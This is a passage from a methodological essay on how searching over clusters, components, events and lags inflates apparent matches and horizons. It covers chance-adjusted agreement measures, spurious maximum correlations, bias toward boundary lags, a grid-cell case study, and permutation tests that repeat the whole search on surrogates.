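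These figures assume independent points, and autocorrelation makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher takes one component and one event from the running example and splits each series at zero into high and low steps. The chance level would be 50.9% if the 2,000 steps were independent, but it is about 53% with the autocorrelation of these series. Learning the pairing from separate data, which a later section covers, is one way to avoid the problem.

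Many-to-one accuracy has a different weakness, which is that it rises as clusters are added. Splitting a cluster in two can't reduce the number of correct guesses, because both parts can keep the old label, and if one part has a different majority the number goes up. The formula above also gives the size of this effect when 100 points have random clusters and two equally likely labels:

| Random clusters | Points in each | Expected many-to-one accuracy |
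|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 54.0% |
| 2 | 50 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 62.3% |
| 50 | 2 | 75.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 100% |

A many-to-one accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the number of clusters and the amount of data in each.

### Unrelated partitions that appear to agree

Unequal cluster sizes can push the chance level much higher. Oehlschlägel imagines an algorithm that is supposed to find the one outlier among 100 cases but picks a case at random. Someone runs it twice and matches the two results by maximising the trace, the sum of the diagonal of the table that counts how often each pair of labels occurs together. When both groupings have the same number of clusters, this is the same as the best one-to-one assignment.

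| | How often | Normal in both | Normal, then outlier | Outlier, then normal | Outlier in both | On the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs pick the same case | 1% | 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| The runs pick different cases | 99% | 98 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 98 |
| Average | | 98.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 98.02 |

The two runs are unrelated, yet they agree on 98.02% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from the group sizes alone, is zero. Similarly, a component active on 1% of steps and an unrelated event that occurs on 1% of steps agree on about 98% of steps, because both are absent from nearly all of them.

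Oehlschlägel proposes that the matching maximise a different score. Each cell's score is the squared difference between its actual and expected counts, divided by the expected count, with a minus sign if the actual count is lower. The expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of cases. When the two runs pick different cases, the "outlier in both" cell has an expected count of 0.01 and an actual count of 0, so it scores −0.01. The two off-diagonal cells score about +0.0001 each. The algorithm therefore pairs "outlier" with "normal", and the average agreement falls from 98% to 3%. This pairing is useless for interpreting the clusters, but the low agreement correctly shows that there was nothing to interpret.

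The paper is about combining repeated clusterings of the same data, where inflated agreement is harmful because later steps rely on it. Matching components to events has the same problem whenever the events are rare.

### What chance-adjusted measures correct

The adjusted Rand index avoids matching altogether. It starts from the Rand index, which is the share of all pairs of moments that the two groupings treat alike, either putting both moments in the same group or separating them. Unrelated groupings often have a high Rand index, because with many groups most pairs are separate in both. The adjusted version is

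(R − E) / (1 − E),

where R is the Rand index and E is its average over random tables with the same row and column totals. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones average 0. For the table of clusters and moves, the Rand index is 0.57 and the adjusted index is 0.03. Adjusted mutual information makes the same kind of correction to mutual information, which otherwise grows with the number of codes. *Normalised* mutual information, which Okcu and colleagues used for their 12 clusters, only changes the scale and keeps the upward bias.

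The adjustment makes the number harder to interpret. A matching error of 0.02 means that relabelling 2% of the points would make the groupings identical, but it is hard to say what an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 means, as Chacón (2019) points out in *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance*. Even comparing 0.82 for one pair of groupings with 0.73 for another is risky, because E may differ between the pairs. Chacón also cites work showing that other definitions of "random" can lead to different conclusions.

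Gagolewski prefers normalised clustering accuracy, which keeps the matching. For each event, it takes the share of that event's moments that fall in the matched cluster, rescaled so that an even spread over all the clusters counts as 0 and a perfect match counts as 1. It then averages these values over the events, so rare events count as much as common ones, and uses the pairing that gives the highest average. The table of clusters and moves scores 0.14. When the outlier algorithm picks two different cases, the score is about 0.01 instead of 98%.

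This measure corrects for unequal sizes but not for chance. In the coin-flip example with 10 moments, it averages 0.25 if five moves are left and five are right. A reviewer of the paper objected that an index with a minimum of 0 can't also average 0 on random groupings, and Gagolewski accepts that adjustment for chance may be preferable in some applications. A test for look-ahead is one of them, because it must first establish whether any relation exists.

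*Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (Bach, Nguyen Hong and Do, 2026) reports both matched accuracy and normalised mutual information for several image models. Two of the models have nearly equal mutual information (0.611 and 0.599), but their accuracies differ by 12.4 percentage points (66.5% and 54.1%). This may be because one-to-one matching counts half of a class as wrong when a model splits it evenly between two clusters, while mutual information penalises the split much less.

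None of these corrections allows for autocorrelation. Oehlschlägel points out that neighbouring points in space tend to end up in the same cluster even if the data contain no real clusters, so agreement looks too good even after a correction for chance. Similarly, neighbouring moments in a game tend to share both a cluster and an event, and two unrelated, slowly changing sequences have an adjusted Rand index slightly above zero on average.

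### One matching per video, per activity or for everything

A researcher also has to decide how much data a single matching covers. This choice matters in unsupervised action segmentation, where a program divides the frames of cooking or repair videos into clusters and researchers match the clusters with actions that people have labelled, such as "pour milk". The survey *Temporal Action Segmentation* by Ding, Sener and Yao (2022) distinguishes three scopes: a separate matching for each video, one for all videos of the same activity (such as making coffee), and one for the whole data set.

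Lin, Kukleva and colleagues (2023), in *TAEC*, scored the same method with the same number of clusters at two of these scopes. Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FIS-OT*, did so for a newer method. The figures are the percentages of frames with the right action:

| Method | Videos | One matching per activity | One matching per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Kukleva and colleagues | Breakfast | 50.3 | 64.3 |
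| Lin, Kukleva and colleagues | YouTube Instructions | 46.6 | 67.9 |
| Lin, Kukleva and colleagues | 50 Salads, 19 actions | 26.6 | 50.2 |
| Peng and colleagues | Breakfast | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Peng and colleagues | 50 Salads, detailed actions | 44.9 | 67.7 |

Matching over the whole data set lowers the score further. Ding and Yao (2021), in *Temporal Action Segmentation with High-level Complex Activity Labels*, got 28.9% on Breakfast with one matching per activity and 19.2% with a single matching for all ten activities, both without the smoothing steps they added later. In Breakfast, 13 of the 48 actions occur in more than one activity, so with a single matching, the same cluster has to match "take cup" in both the coffee and chocolate milk activities.

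*Temporally Consistent Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Action Segmentation* (2024) notes that matching per video tends to give much more favourable results. *Joint Visual-Temporal Embedding for Unsupervised Learning of Actions in Untrimmed Sequences* (2020) explains that this is because a cluster's label can change from one video to the next. Cluster 3 can be "pour milk" in one video and "crack egg" in another, and both count as correct. This is reasonable if the aim is only to find where one action ends and the next begins. But Breakfast has 1,712 videos, so per-video matching picks the best pairing 1,712 times instead of 10, each time using much less data. Part of the higher score must therefore come from the chance effect described above, but the published percentages don't show how much.

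Matching separately for each video can also hide differences between methods. On Breakfast, the method of Lin, Kukleva and colleagues beat a simpler one based on k-means by 7.4 percentage points with one matching per activity, but by 3.1 points with one matching per video.

The number of clusters matters at every scope. When Ding and Yao increased theirs from 50 to 60, accuracy per activity fell from 53.1% to 49.9%, because frames in unmatched clusters automatically count as errors. With one matching for all videos, reducing the number from 50 to 30 raised frame accuracy from 19.2% to 20.2% but lowered the average accuracy per action from 8.4% to 7.6%. Such a gain can be misleading because frame accuracy mostly reflects the long actions, and in Breakfast "fry pancake" takes up 639 times as many frames as "take butter".

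For a claim about look-ahead, the same matching should apply to every game or text the claim covers. If a cluster means "a box will move left" in one game and "a box will move right" in the next, nobody could use it to predict a new game. Redoing the matching for each newly trained set of components is fine, because the components are numbered arbitrarily.

### Assignment across many lags

A search over lags produces a separate table of scores for every lag, 50 of them in the running example. The order in which the researcher picks lags and pairs can change the result. Suppose two components and two events have these correlations:

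| | Event X, lag 2 | Event Y, lag 2 | Event X, lag 10 | Event Y, lag 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Component B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

One option is to replace each cell by its maximum over lags and then assign. This gives A–X at lag 2 and B–Y at lag 10, with a total of 0.98. If both pairs must share a lag, the best choice is A–Y and B–X at lag 2, with a total of 0.85. Assigning separately at each lag gives A–Y and B–X at lag 2, but A–X and B–Y at lag 10.

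Taking the maximum first makes sense if each component may have its own horizon. However, every score in the table is then the best of 50, so the scores are already too high before assignment begins. Any set of 8 pairs has 50⁸, or about 39 trillion, possible combinations of lags, compared with 50 if all pairs share a lag and one if the researcher fixes the lag beforehand. The maximum also hides the shape of each curve, so a component that scores 0.40 at every lag ranks below one that reaches 0.41 at a single lag.

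Using the same lag for all components makes the search much smaller, but it misses components that match events at other lags. It works best when there is a reason to expect a particular lag, such as when every event comes a fixed number of steps after a decision.

Assigning components to events separately at each lag has the same problem as matching each video separately. If a researcher plots the best accuracy against the lag, the components may swap events from one point on the curve to the next. A high value at lag 40 therefore does not show that the components, as matched at lag 5, predict events 40 steps ahead. The chance level also rises at longer lags because fewer observations remain, as does the bias of mutual information. For the 40 games of 50 moves, with two clusters and two equally common moves, the chance level of optimal matching is 51.0% at lag 10, 52.0% at lag 40 and 56.3%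 at lag 49, even without autocorrelation.

A safer method is to choose the pairs at one lag and keep them fixed when computing scores at the others. The curve then describes the same components at every lag, although it will tend to peak at the lag used to choose them.

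## How the search inflates both the match and the apparent horizon

Any assignment rule favours pairs with high scores, and in the running example every high score is due to chance. A researcher who reports the best match also reports its lag, which is also due to chance and falls at the edge of the tested range more often than one would expect.

### The highest of many chance scores

In the running example, the correlation between two unrelated series has a standard deviation of 0.099. A correlation above 0.35 or below -0.35 is about 3.5 standard deviations from zero, which happens in roughly one in 2,500 unrelated pairs. Each lag has 1,600 pairs, so searching all the pairs at one lag gives about an even chance of finding such a correlation.

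For a normally distributed score, the probability of exceeding z standard deviations shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2). Among N independent scores, about N·e^(−z²/2) will therefore be that high. This number falls to one when z²/2 = ln N, so the highest score should be around

z = √(2 ln N).

This rule gives the right growth but overshoots a little. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, study the "maximum spurious correlation", which is the best correlation between a response and any of N variables that have nothing to do with it. For independent variables and a large N, their limiting distribution implies a median of about

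√(2 ln N − ln ln N − 0.41)

standard deviations. The last column below multiplies this by 0.099.

| Independent scores searched | √(2 ln N) | Median of the highest | As a correlation in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.70 | 0.27 |
| 1,600 (all pairs at one lag) | 3.84 | 3.51 | 0.35 |
| 80,000 (all pairs at all lags) | 4.75 | 4.44 | 0.44 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.64 | 5.35 | 0.53 |

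0.44 is too high because the 80,000 scores are not independent. A pair's correlation at lag 20 is almost the same as at lag 21, so checking the second lag adds little chance of finding a high score. 0.35 is too low because the search over all lags includes the search at one lag, so it can't find a lower maximum. The true median must therefore lie between the two. A standard formula for how often a smooth random curve crosses a given height gives about 0.39, the value expected if each pair had about five independent lags instead of 50. These figures are all normal approximations, which become less reliable far from zero, so the second decimal place means little.

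The maximum grows slowly with N, so restricting the search lowers it only slightly. Testing one lag instead of 50 reduces the largest chance correlation from 0.39 to 0.35. Recording four times as many steps would halve it, because the standard deviation would halve.

The search also inflates real correlations. Suppose one component in the running example has a true correlation of 0.30 with an event. Its measured correlation varies around 0.30 from one recording to the next, and the best unrelated pair usually reaches 0.39, so the real match ranks first in only about one search in five. When it does rank first, its measured correlation is usually above 0.39, and the researcher will overestimate the true correlation.

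Components in a real network also resemble one another, which reduces the number of independent tries, but the effect is usually modest. In a simulation with 1,000 variables, Fan and colleagues made 500 of them correlate with one another at 0.8, and the distribution of the best chance correlation changed little. The best chance correlation depends on the logarithm of the number of variables, so halving that number has little effect.

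Autocorrelation has a much larger effect. In *On the Impact of Serial Dependence on Penalized Regression Methods*, Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli generated ten unrelated series of 100 steps and recorded the largest of the 45 pairwise correlations, repeating this 5,000 times at each of five levels of autocorrelation. The more slowly the series changed, the larger this maximum became. At the highest level, 0.95, the 100 steps are equivalent to only about five independent observations.

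Combining components raises the correlation that chance can produce even further. If a researcher predicts an event from the best s components together, the squared correlation that chance can produce is roughly the sum of the s highest squared scores, divided by the number of observations. For one event at one lag in the running example, the best of the 200 components reaches a correlation of about 0.29 by chance, and the best five together reach about 0.57. Fan and colleagues, for example, predicted the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements. A standard selection method picked 25 of these, and the prediction correlated at 0.92 with the real values, but the single best of 47,292 unrelated measurements would already reach about 0.46. Fan and colleagues propose comparing such a fit with the distribution of the best fit that the same number of unrelated variables could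 give, and calling the discovery spurious if the fit falls below the 90th or 95th percentile.

### Choices that enlarge the search

The figure of 80,000 counts components, events and lags. It already allows for both signs, since a strong negative correlation would count as a match. If the researcher had committed to positive correlations beforehand, the independent approximation would fall from 0.44 to 0.42. Most projects involve other choices that never appear in the reported size of the search. In the following invented case, the researcher tries several versions of the analysis and reports the best one:

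| Choice | What the researcher tried | Factor by which the search grows |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial offset | The event on the component's own square and the eight squares around it | 9 |
| Layer | Three layers | 3 |
| Dictionary size | 200, 400 and 800 features instead of 200 | 7 |
| Training seed | Five dictionaries from different random starting points | 5 |
| Smoothing window | Four widths | 4 |
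| Discarded events | Four more events, dropped because nothing matched them | 1.5 |

Together these choices make the search 5,670 times as large, with about 454 million scores. If all the scores were independent, the best chance correlation would rise from 0.44 to about 0.60. The real increase would be smaller, because training a dictionary from a new starting point produces many of the same features and neighbouring squares often have similar events. Multiplying the factors therefore doesn't give the equivalent number of independent scores, which is the main reason to estimate the effect by repeating the whole search on altered data.

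Dropped events are the easiest to forget. If researchers test twelve events and report only eight, readers can't tell that the other four were tested, but any of those four would have been reported if it had scored high.

Smoothing enlarges the search and also makes each score noisier. Suppose a researcher takes two unrelated series with no autocorrelation and replaces each value in both with a ten-step average. Neighbouring averages now share most of their values, so 2,000 steps are worth only about 300 independent observations. Chance correlations become about 2.6 times as large, a bigger increase than all the factors in the table produce together. There may also be no agreed settings to use. For example, researchers who study how two people's heart rates or movements synchronise correlate short windows of the recordings at various lags. According to *Quantifying Physiological Synchrony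 through Windowed Cross-Correlation Analysis*, the window length and the largest lag affect the result, and guidelines for choosing them are lacking.

### Why the best lag is often the wrong one

Choosing the highest score also chooses a lag, which researchers tend to read as the component's horizon. That lag can be badly wrong even when the relation is real. Suppose there are 100 independent observations, and a component correlates at 0.20 with an event at lag 5 and not at all at the other 49 lags. The score at lag 5 will be around two standard deviations from zero, but the best of the other 49 is usually around 2.5, so lag 5 has the highest score only about a third of the time. In another third of cases, the highest score has both the wrong lag and the wrong sign, so a component that becomes active before an event appears to go quiet before it. With 400 observations, the correct lag has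 the highest score about nine times in ten.

In that example the wrong lags can be anywhere in the range. When the series are autocorrelated, neighbouring lags have similar scores, so the error is more often picking the wrong part of a broad hump. Astronomers have met this problem when estimating how far gas is from a galaxy's bright core, which they do by measuring how long after the core the gas brightens. *On the Reliability of Cross‐Correlation Function Lag Determinations in Active Galactic Nuclei* reports that delays read from the peak of the correlation are biased and vary a great deal because of short recordings and slow trends, rather than measurement noise or irregular sampling. The measured delay for the galaxy NGC 5548 changed from year to year, but this could have happened without any change in the galaxy. Removing the slow trends first improves the estimates substantially.

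Unlimited data would not always solve the problem either. *Estimating time delays for constructing dynamical networks* (Martin and Davidsen, 2014) cites earlier work showing that, in some simple autocorrelated systems, the correlation peaks at a lag other than the true one. For example, the recipe used throughout can be set up so that each value of the event is 0.95 times its previous value, plus the component's value one step earlier, plus noise. The component then acts on the event after exactly one step, but the correlation peaks at lag 10, ten times the true delay, because the event accumulates the effects of many past component values and those values resemble one another.

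### The pull towards the longest lags

If long lags leave fewer pairs, their scores are noisier, so the highest score is more likely to occur at a long lag by chance. In the earlier case of 40 games with 50 moves each, 1,600 pairs of moves remain at lag 10 and only 40 at lag 49. Even if the moves were independent, the best of 1,600 unrelated component-event combinations would score about 0.09 at lag 10 and over 0.5 at lag 49. A search over all lags would nearly always pick lag 49, wrongly suggesting that the network represents events 49 moves ahead. Dividing each score by its own standard deviation or using the same number of pairs at every lag removes this particular bias.

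Martin and Davidsen found that the bias can persist even with equal numbers of pairs. They studied climate networks, which link two places if their temperatures correlate at some delay. They used daily temperatures from the tropical Pacific between 1979 and 2008, after subtracting the usual temperature for the date. To compare two places, the method took a fixed year of data from one, shifted the other's data by up to 200 days in either direction, and kept the lag with the strongest correlation. Even after a fairly elaborate procedure for discarding weak links, many of the remaining links had a lag of exactly 200 days. When the researchers changed the largest allowed lag, these links clustered at the new limit, which would not happen if the delays were physical.

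Their score was a simple average of products,

C(h) = (1/m) Σ x(t)·y(t+h),

where the sum covers the same m values of x at every lag. To see why its maximum tends towards the ends, consider the extreme case in which x always equals 1. The score at each lag is then just the average of m consecutive values of y. Moving to the next lag drops the oldest value and adds a new one, so the score changes by a random amount. If the y values are independent and the range of lags is no longer than m, these changes are uncorrelated, and the curve of scores is a random walk.

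Random walks often reach their highest point near the start or the end. A walk that drifts upwards is highest when it stops, and one that drifts downwards is highest when it begins. For a walk of L steps, the probability that the maximum comes at step n is

P(n) = C(2n, n) · C(2(L−n), L−n) / 2^(2L),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Over 50 lags (L = 49), this gives 8.0% for the first lag and 8.0% for the last, but only 1.3% for each lag in the middle. If all lags were equally likely, each would have 2%. The formula is closely related to Paul Lévy's arcsine law, which describes how much of its time a random walk spends above its starting point and has the same U shape.

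A constant x is unrealistic, but Martin and Davidsen showed in simulations that the bias approaches this limit in two more realistic situations. In the first, the average of x is large compared with its fluctuations, as in a network channel with a large constant offset. In the second, the autocorrelation of x decays very slowly. Using a longer stretch of data does not reduce the bias, because the shape of the walk stays the same.

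The ordinary correlation coefficient greatly reduces the bias because it recomputes the averages and standard deviations at each lag. For independent values, the remaining effect was tiny and in the opposite direction. For series with very long-lasting autocorrelation, the chosen lags still clustered at the extremes.

The running example uses the ordinary correlation and thousands of steps, but it still shows a mild version of the effect. A chance match is a hump many lags wide. Some humps are still rising at lag 50, where the search stops, so their highest score within the range is at lag 50. The search therefore picks lag 50 several times as often as any lag in the middle. The same is true of lag 1, where the range cuts off humps on the other side, but only the excess at lag 50 exaggerates the horizon. A researcher whose best match is at the last lag can extend the range and see whether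 the peak stays there.

### A remedy that treats time as a loop

Martin and Davidsen recommend calculating the correlations with the Fourier transform, which expresses each series as a sum of waves. Multiplying one transform by the conjugate of the other and transforming back gives the scores at all lags at once. The procedure treats the data as a loop, so a value that leaves one end of the window re-enters at the other. The walk must therefore return to where it started, and no lag is at an end. This works only if the researcher considers all the lags around the loop.

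They applied this method to a random tenth of the links that had a lag of 200 days in either direction. The new lags clustered around zero, and only about 0.8% of the links kept their original lag. Pairs with a new lag of zero also tended to be closer together than the reanalysed links in general, which makes physical sense because nearby places share their weather. Many pairs still had very long lags, and Martin and Davidsen think these links are probably spurious.

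Wrapping the data around is a serious drawback for games and texts. In a 50-move game, a lag of 40 leaves 10 genuine pairs, and wrapping adds 40 more that pair the activity at one move with the event ten moves earlier. The score would then mostly measure how well the activity reflects past events. The method suits long, unbroken recordings whose character stays roughly constant, with lags that are short relative to the recording.

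A significance threshold doesn't correct the bias in the selected lag. With equal numbers of pairs, chance scores in Martin and Davidsen's setting have the same distribution at every lag, so a threshold based on surrogates would also be the same at every lag. A stricter threshold at long lags would make real long delays needlessly hard to detect. The bias affects which lag has the highest score, so a match can pass a good test of its size and still have the wrong horizon. To judge the lag, the researcher can record the highest-scoring lag in each surrogate and compare the lag found in the real data with that distribution.

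### Grid cells sorted by their best shift

A recent study of mouse brains depends on this kind of choice. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that become active at many places arranged in a hexagonal pattern. In *Retrospective Grid Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Encode Past Paths*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked whether some of these cells represent where the animal has been or will be, instead of where it is. They recorded 9,266 neurons from eight mice exploring a box 80 cm wide.

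For each neuron, the researchers paired its activity with the mouse's position shifted some distance back or ahead along its path, and mapped where the neuron was active. They then measured how hexagonal the map was with a grid score. A hexagonal pattern matches itself when rotated by 60 or 120 degrees but not by 30, 90 or 150, and the score compares the correlations at these two sets of angles. The score already involved a search, because the researchers calculated it for rings of 30 different sizes and kept the highest value. They then chose the shift with the highest grid score.

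To qualify, a cell needed a grid score above 0.56 and a best shift of less than half the distance between neighbouring places in its grid. Qualifying cells whose best shift was within 3 cm of the actual position counted as "present" cells, and the rest as "retrospective" or "prospective".

| Group | Share of grid cells | Average best shift | Grid spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective (959 cells) | 36.4% | 15.7 cm behind | 56.5 cm |
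| Present | 12.4% | 0.3 cm ahead | 54.5 cm |
| Prospective (1,465 cells) | 51.2% | 12.4 cm ahead | 55.5 cm |

Noise alone could explain why nearly nine grid cells in ten appear to represent the past or future. If the best shift were pure noise, spread evenly over the allowed range of about 28 cm in each direction, 11% of the cells would fall within 3 cm of zero and count as present. The others would have an average shift of 15.5 cm on either side. If instead every cell represented the present and noise moved its best shift by a typical 15 cm, about 17% would count as present, and the past and future groups would have average shifts of 12.4 cm. Both sets of figures are close to the real ones. Noise is likely to move the best shift a good deal, because at a spacing of 56 cm only two or three of a cell's preferred places fit in the box.

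The threshold is the 95th percentile of scores from shuffled data, in which the researchers moved each neuron's activity in time relative to the mouse's path. If they did not also score each shuffled cell at its best shift, more than 5% of cells without any grid would pass. If the search were equivalent to choosing the best of five independent shifts (a guess, for illustration), 23% would pass, compared with the about 30% of recorded neurons that did.

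Liu and colleagues ran several checks for an artefact. The proportions of the three groups were different in cells without a grid and in shuffled data. Most cells stayed in the same group after moderate changes to the smoothing or the 3 cm limit. Retrospective cells also appeared in electrode recordings and in public data from mice and rats, and maps at the backward shift contained more information about position by a second measure. These results are some evidence against an artefact, but new data sets analysed with the same search would reproduce its biases. The second measure was also computed from the same activity, so noise that improves the grid score may improve it too.

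The comparison across days is more persuasive. Some cells had several peaks, and their best shifts varied from day to day, but they largely kept their preferred direction. Noise would not tend to produce the same shift on different days. The prospective group is also 50% larger than the other group, whereas noise centred on zero would make them equal. At least some of the shifts are therefore probably real, even though the groups' sizes and average shifts are poor evidence for this.

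An experiment in darkness suggests how much choosing the shift can raise a score. For 112 retrospective cells, the average grid score was 0.88 in the light. In the dark it fell to 0.04 at the shift chosen in the light, and only 8% of the cells stayed above the threshold. When the researchers chose a new best shift for each cell from the dark data, the average rose to 0.62, which is above the threshold. Yet these new shifts centred on zero and did not differ significantly from those of shuffled data. Some cells may have kept a real grid at a different shift, but much of the increase from 0.04 to 0.62 probably came from the search.

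The same reasoning applies to the score of 0.88, since the researchers chose those shifts because they gave high scores in the light. Part of the drop in score in darkness would have happened in any new recording, even one made in the light. The researchers could measure that part by choosing each cell's shift in one lit session and scoring the cell at that shift in another.

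## Permutation tests that repeat the whole search

A correlation of 0.39 would be remarkable for a pair chosen in advance, but in the running example a search through 80,000 scores usually finds one that high. To judge a match, a researcher needs to know how high the best score would be if no component were related to any event. In the running example this follows from the recipe, but real recordings have no known recipe, so the researcher has to estimate it by repeating the search on many surrogates.

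### The procedure

1. List the search family, including every component, event, lag, sign, offset and setting that could have become the reported match.
2. Run the search on the real data and keep the highest score.
3. Make a surrogate by altering the events so that they lose their link with the activity but keep their other structure, above all their autocorrelation.
4. Run the whole search on the surrogate, making every choice afresh, and record the highest score, whichever component, event and lag it comes from.
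5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times.
6. Count the surrogates whose highest score is at least as high as the real one. If there are b of them out of B, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

The highest score of each search is called the maximum statistic. The formula adds 1 because the real data count as one of the possible arrangements, which keeps the p-value above zero. The smallest possible p-value is 0.05 with 19 surrogates and about 0.001 with 1,000. With 1,000 surrogates, the estimate of a true p-value of 0.05 will usually fall between 0.036 and 0.064.

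In the running example, the approximation that gave a typical maximum of 0.39 gives a permutation limit of about 0.45, which only 5% of searches exceed. A researcher whose best match is 0.39 would get a p-value of about 0.5. The Bonferroni correction, even with the right standard deviation, set the limit at 0.49. The permutation limit is lower because neighbouring lags have nearly the same score in the surrogates, as they do in the real data, so the researcher doesn't have to work out how many of the 80,000 scores are independent.

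The researcher should alter all the events together, for instance by shifting them by the same amount. Altering each one separately would remove any resemblance between events, which would give the surrogate searches more independent chances of a high score than the real search had.

Chance correlations vary more widely for slow components than for fast ones, so the slow components would supply nearly all the surrogate maxima and set a limit that few fast components could reach. The researcher can avoid this by dividing each score by its standard deviation across the surrogates before taking the maximum.

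### Why the whole search has to be repeated

A common shortcut is to test only the winning pair at the winning lag. The comparison is unfair because the real pair is the best of 80,000 scores, while each surrogate supplies a single score. Tests that repeat only part of the search have the same problem to a lesser degree. For the running example, the chances of reaching 0.39 are roughly as follows:

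| What the test repeats on each surrogate | Probability of reaching 0.39 |
|---|---|
| The winning pair at the winning lag | 0.0001 |
| The winning pair at all 50 lags | 0.0004 |
| All 200 components with the winning event, at all lags | 0.08 |
| All 1,600 pairs at the winning lag | 0.13 |
| All pairs at all lags | 0.50 |

Only the last row is correct. A researcher who used the first would report overwhelming evidence for a false match almost every time.

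The mistake with lags is easy to make even with only one pair. *Subtle methodological variations substantially impact correlation test results in ecological time series* compares 30 tests, combining five scores with six kinds of surrogate, on simulated populations of two competing species. It also compares using the real data's best lag for every surrogate (a fixed lag) with finding the best lag for each surrogate separately (tailored lags). Fixed lags can greatly increase the number of false positives, so tailored lags are preferable.

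The components don't have to be retrained for each surrogate if they were learned from activity alone and the surrogates alter only the events, because every surrogate would yield the same components. If the researcher trained dictionaries of three sizes and kept the one with the best match, the search on each surrogate must also choose among the three, which takes more scoring but no more training.

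Retraining is necessary if the events influenced the training, as in Poupart's chess dictionary, where the training penalty depended on which continuation a board came from. It is also necessary if the surrogates alter the raw activity. Few researchers have the compute to train a large dictionary 1,000 times, which is a good reason to alter the events rather than the activity.

### What to shuffle

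Each way of making a surrogate relies on an assumption:

| What the researcher does | What stays the same | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles individual time points | The values, but not their order | The series has no autocorrelation |
| Shifts one series and moves the overhang to the other end | The order, except at one join | The series behaves like a loop |
| Shifts one series and discards the overhang | The order | One of the series is stationary |
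| Randomises the phases of the waves that make up a series | The strength of each wave | The series is stationary, its ends meet, and it resembles filtered noise |
| Swaps whole episodes or sessions | Everything within an episode | The episodes are interchangeable |
| Draws new events from the original random rule | All the activity | The experimenter generated the events at random |

Shuffling time points is the simplest method and often the worst. In *Rigorous and flexible statistical tests for correlations*, Yuan (2023) simulated pairs of unrelated island populations and found that this test gave a significant correlation for 30% to 92% of them, depending on how the populations changed over time. Yuan suggests that the method remains common partly because some popular software uses it by default.

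In the running example, shuffling the time points would put the limit for the maximum at about 0.11. The search on the real data finds a maximum of about 0.39, so the test would give a match almost every time. Repeating the whole search doesn't protect against false matches if the surrogates lack the autocorrelation of the real data.

### Harris's comparison of ten methods

Harris (2021), in the bioRxiv preprint *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared ten methods on simulated recordings of ten neurons whose activity drifted slowly over 200 trials. Harris tried to predict a behavioural variable from this activity. The variable either switched between two values in long blocks or drifted like the neurons. The usual significance test for regression gave a significant result in all 1,000 simulations, even when there was no relation. The same problem made most of Meijer's mouse neurons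 appear to follow the price of Bitcoin.

Two methods avoided these false correlations. The pseudosession method draws new behavioural variables from the same random rule that produced the original ones. Session permutation pairs the neural activity of one session with the behaviour of another. With both methods, the p-values were spread evenly, as they should be, when neural activity and behaviour were unrelated, and clustered near zero when they were related.

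Circular shifts, which move values pushed past one end of the series to the other end, gave many more false positives than shifts that discard those values. A drifting series usually ends at a different level from where it began, so joining the two ends creates a sudden jump. Partly because the real series has no such jump, it predicts behaviour better than the shifted series does, and this can be mistaken for a real relationship.

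Phase randomisation has nearly the opposite defect. It represents the series as a sum of waves, moves each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. The result always ends near where it began and contains more fast fluctuations than the original, so it is also a poor comparison. A related method uses wavelets to shuffle the parts of a series separately at each time scale. It did better than phase randomisation but still gave substantially more false positives than shifts that discard the overhang.

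Prewhitening also failed, because a simple autoregressive model did not remove all the slow trends from these neurons. Cross-validation failed too, for reasons the next section explains. False-positive rates among the failed methods reached 100%.

### Shifts that discard the ends

Harris's linear shift is safe when one of the series is stationary. The researcher compares the middle stretch of one series with the simultaneous stretch of the other, then slides the second stretch by up to N steps in either direction. The researcher counts how many of the 2N + 1 positions, including the true (unshifted) one, score at least as well as the true one. The test is significant at level α if this count is at most α(N + 1). With N = 19 and α = 0.05, the true position has to beat all 38 others.

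This rule is deliberately conservative. In Harris's simulations, it gave false positives in 2.7% of cases with the block variable and 2.9% with the drifting one. It still detected a real relation in 100% and 89% of cases, respectively. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a similar test, the truncated time-shift test, and compares it with existing tests on simulated unrelated series. It was the only test that worked in all the stationary systems.

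The guarantee holds for any score, so the score can be the maximum of a whole search. But a search over lags already involves shifting. After a shift of five steps, a real match at lag 20 appears at lag 15 or 25, and the search finds it again. So the shifts need to be at least as long as the range of lags. In the running example, 19 shifts of 50 steps in each direction would use 1,900 of the 2,000 steps.

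Circular shifts use all the data. They join the end of the series to its start, but in the running example the series are stationary and one jump in 2,000 steps barely affects a correlation. However, many of the surrogates overlap. Apart from the effect of the join, shifting all the events by s steps and searching lags 1 to 50 is the same as searching lags s + 1 to s + 50 in the original data, so two shifts that differ by ten steps have 40 lags in common. At most about 40 shifts can be chosen without any two sharing a lag, so 1,000 circular shifts are equivalent to far fewer than 1,000 independent surrogates.

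Shifts within an episode are a poor choice for most games because most games are not stationary. A stationary series can drift a great deal in a single recording, but if boxes tend to reach their goals late in every game, the distribution depends on the move number and the series is not stationary.

### Swapping whole games

For games and texts, pairing the activity from one game with the events from another is usually better. This preserves the autocorrelation of both series and any trend common to all games. If a component rises during every game and boxes reach their goals late in every game, the two will correlate just as strongly after the swap, so the trend alone will not make a match look significant. The 40 games of 50 moves in the earlier example have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orderings, which provides more than enough surrogates.

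However, the games have to be interchangeable. Harris gives the example of an animal whose recordings and performance both deteriorate over successive sessions, so that activity and behaviour are related across sessions even if neither affects the other. Difficulty can have the same effect with a game-playing network. A component that only reflects how crowded a level is could pass the test if certain events are more common in crowded levels. Swapping games only between levels of similar difficulty reduces this problem.

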